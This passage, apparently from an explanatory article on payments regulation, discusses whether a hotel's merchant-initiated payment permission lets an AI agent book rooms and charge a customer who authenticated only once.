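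A hotel site could use such a permission to charge a customer for rooms that an agent books later, and a signed mandate could record the limits. But the rule covers only payments that the merchant initiates. If the agent picks the room and triggers the charge, a bank could say that the customer initiated the payment through a tool and must authenticate it. The hotel would answer that the customer had already authenticated the permission it used to collect the money. If regulators accept the hotel's view, a customer could authenticate once with a fingerprint and an agent could then make purchases for months.
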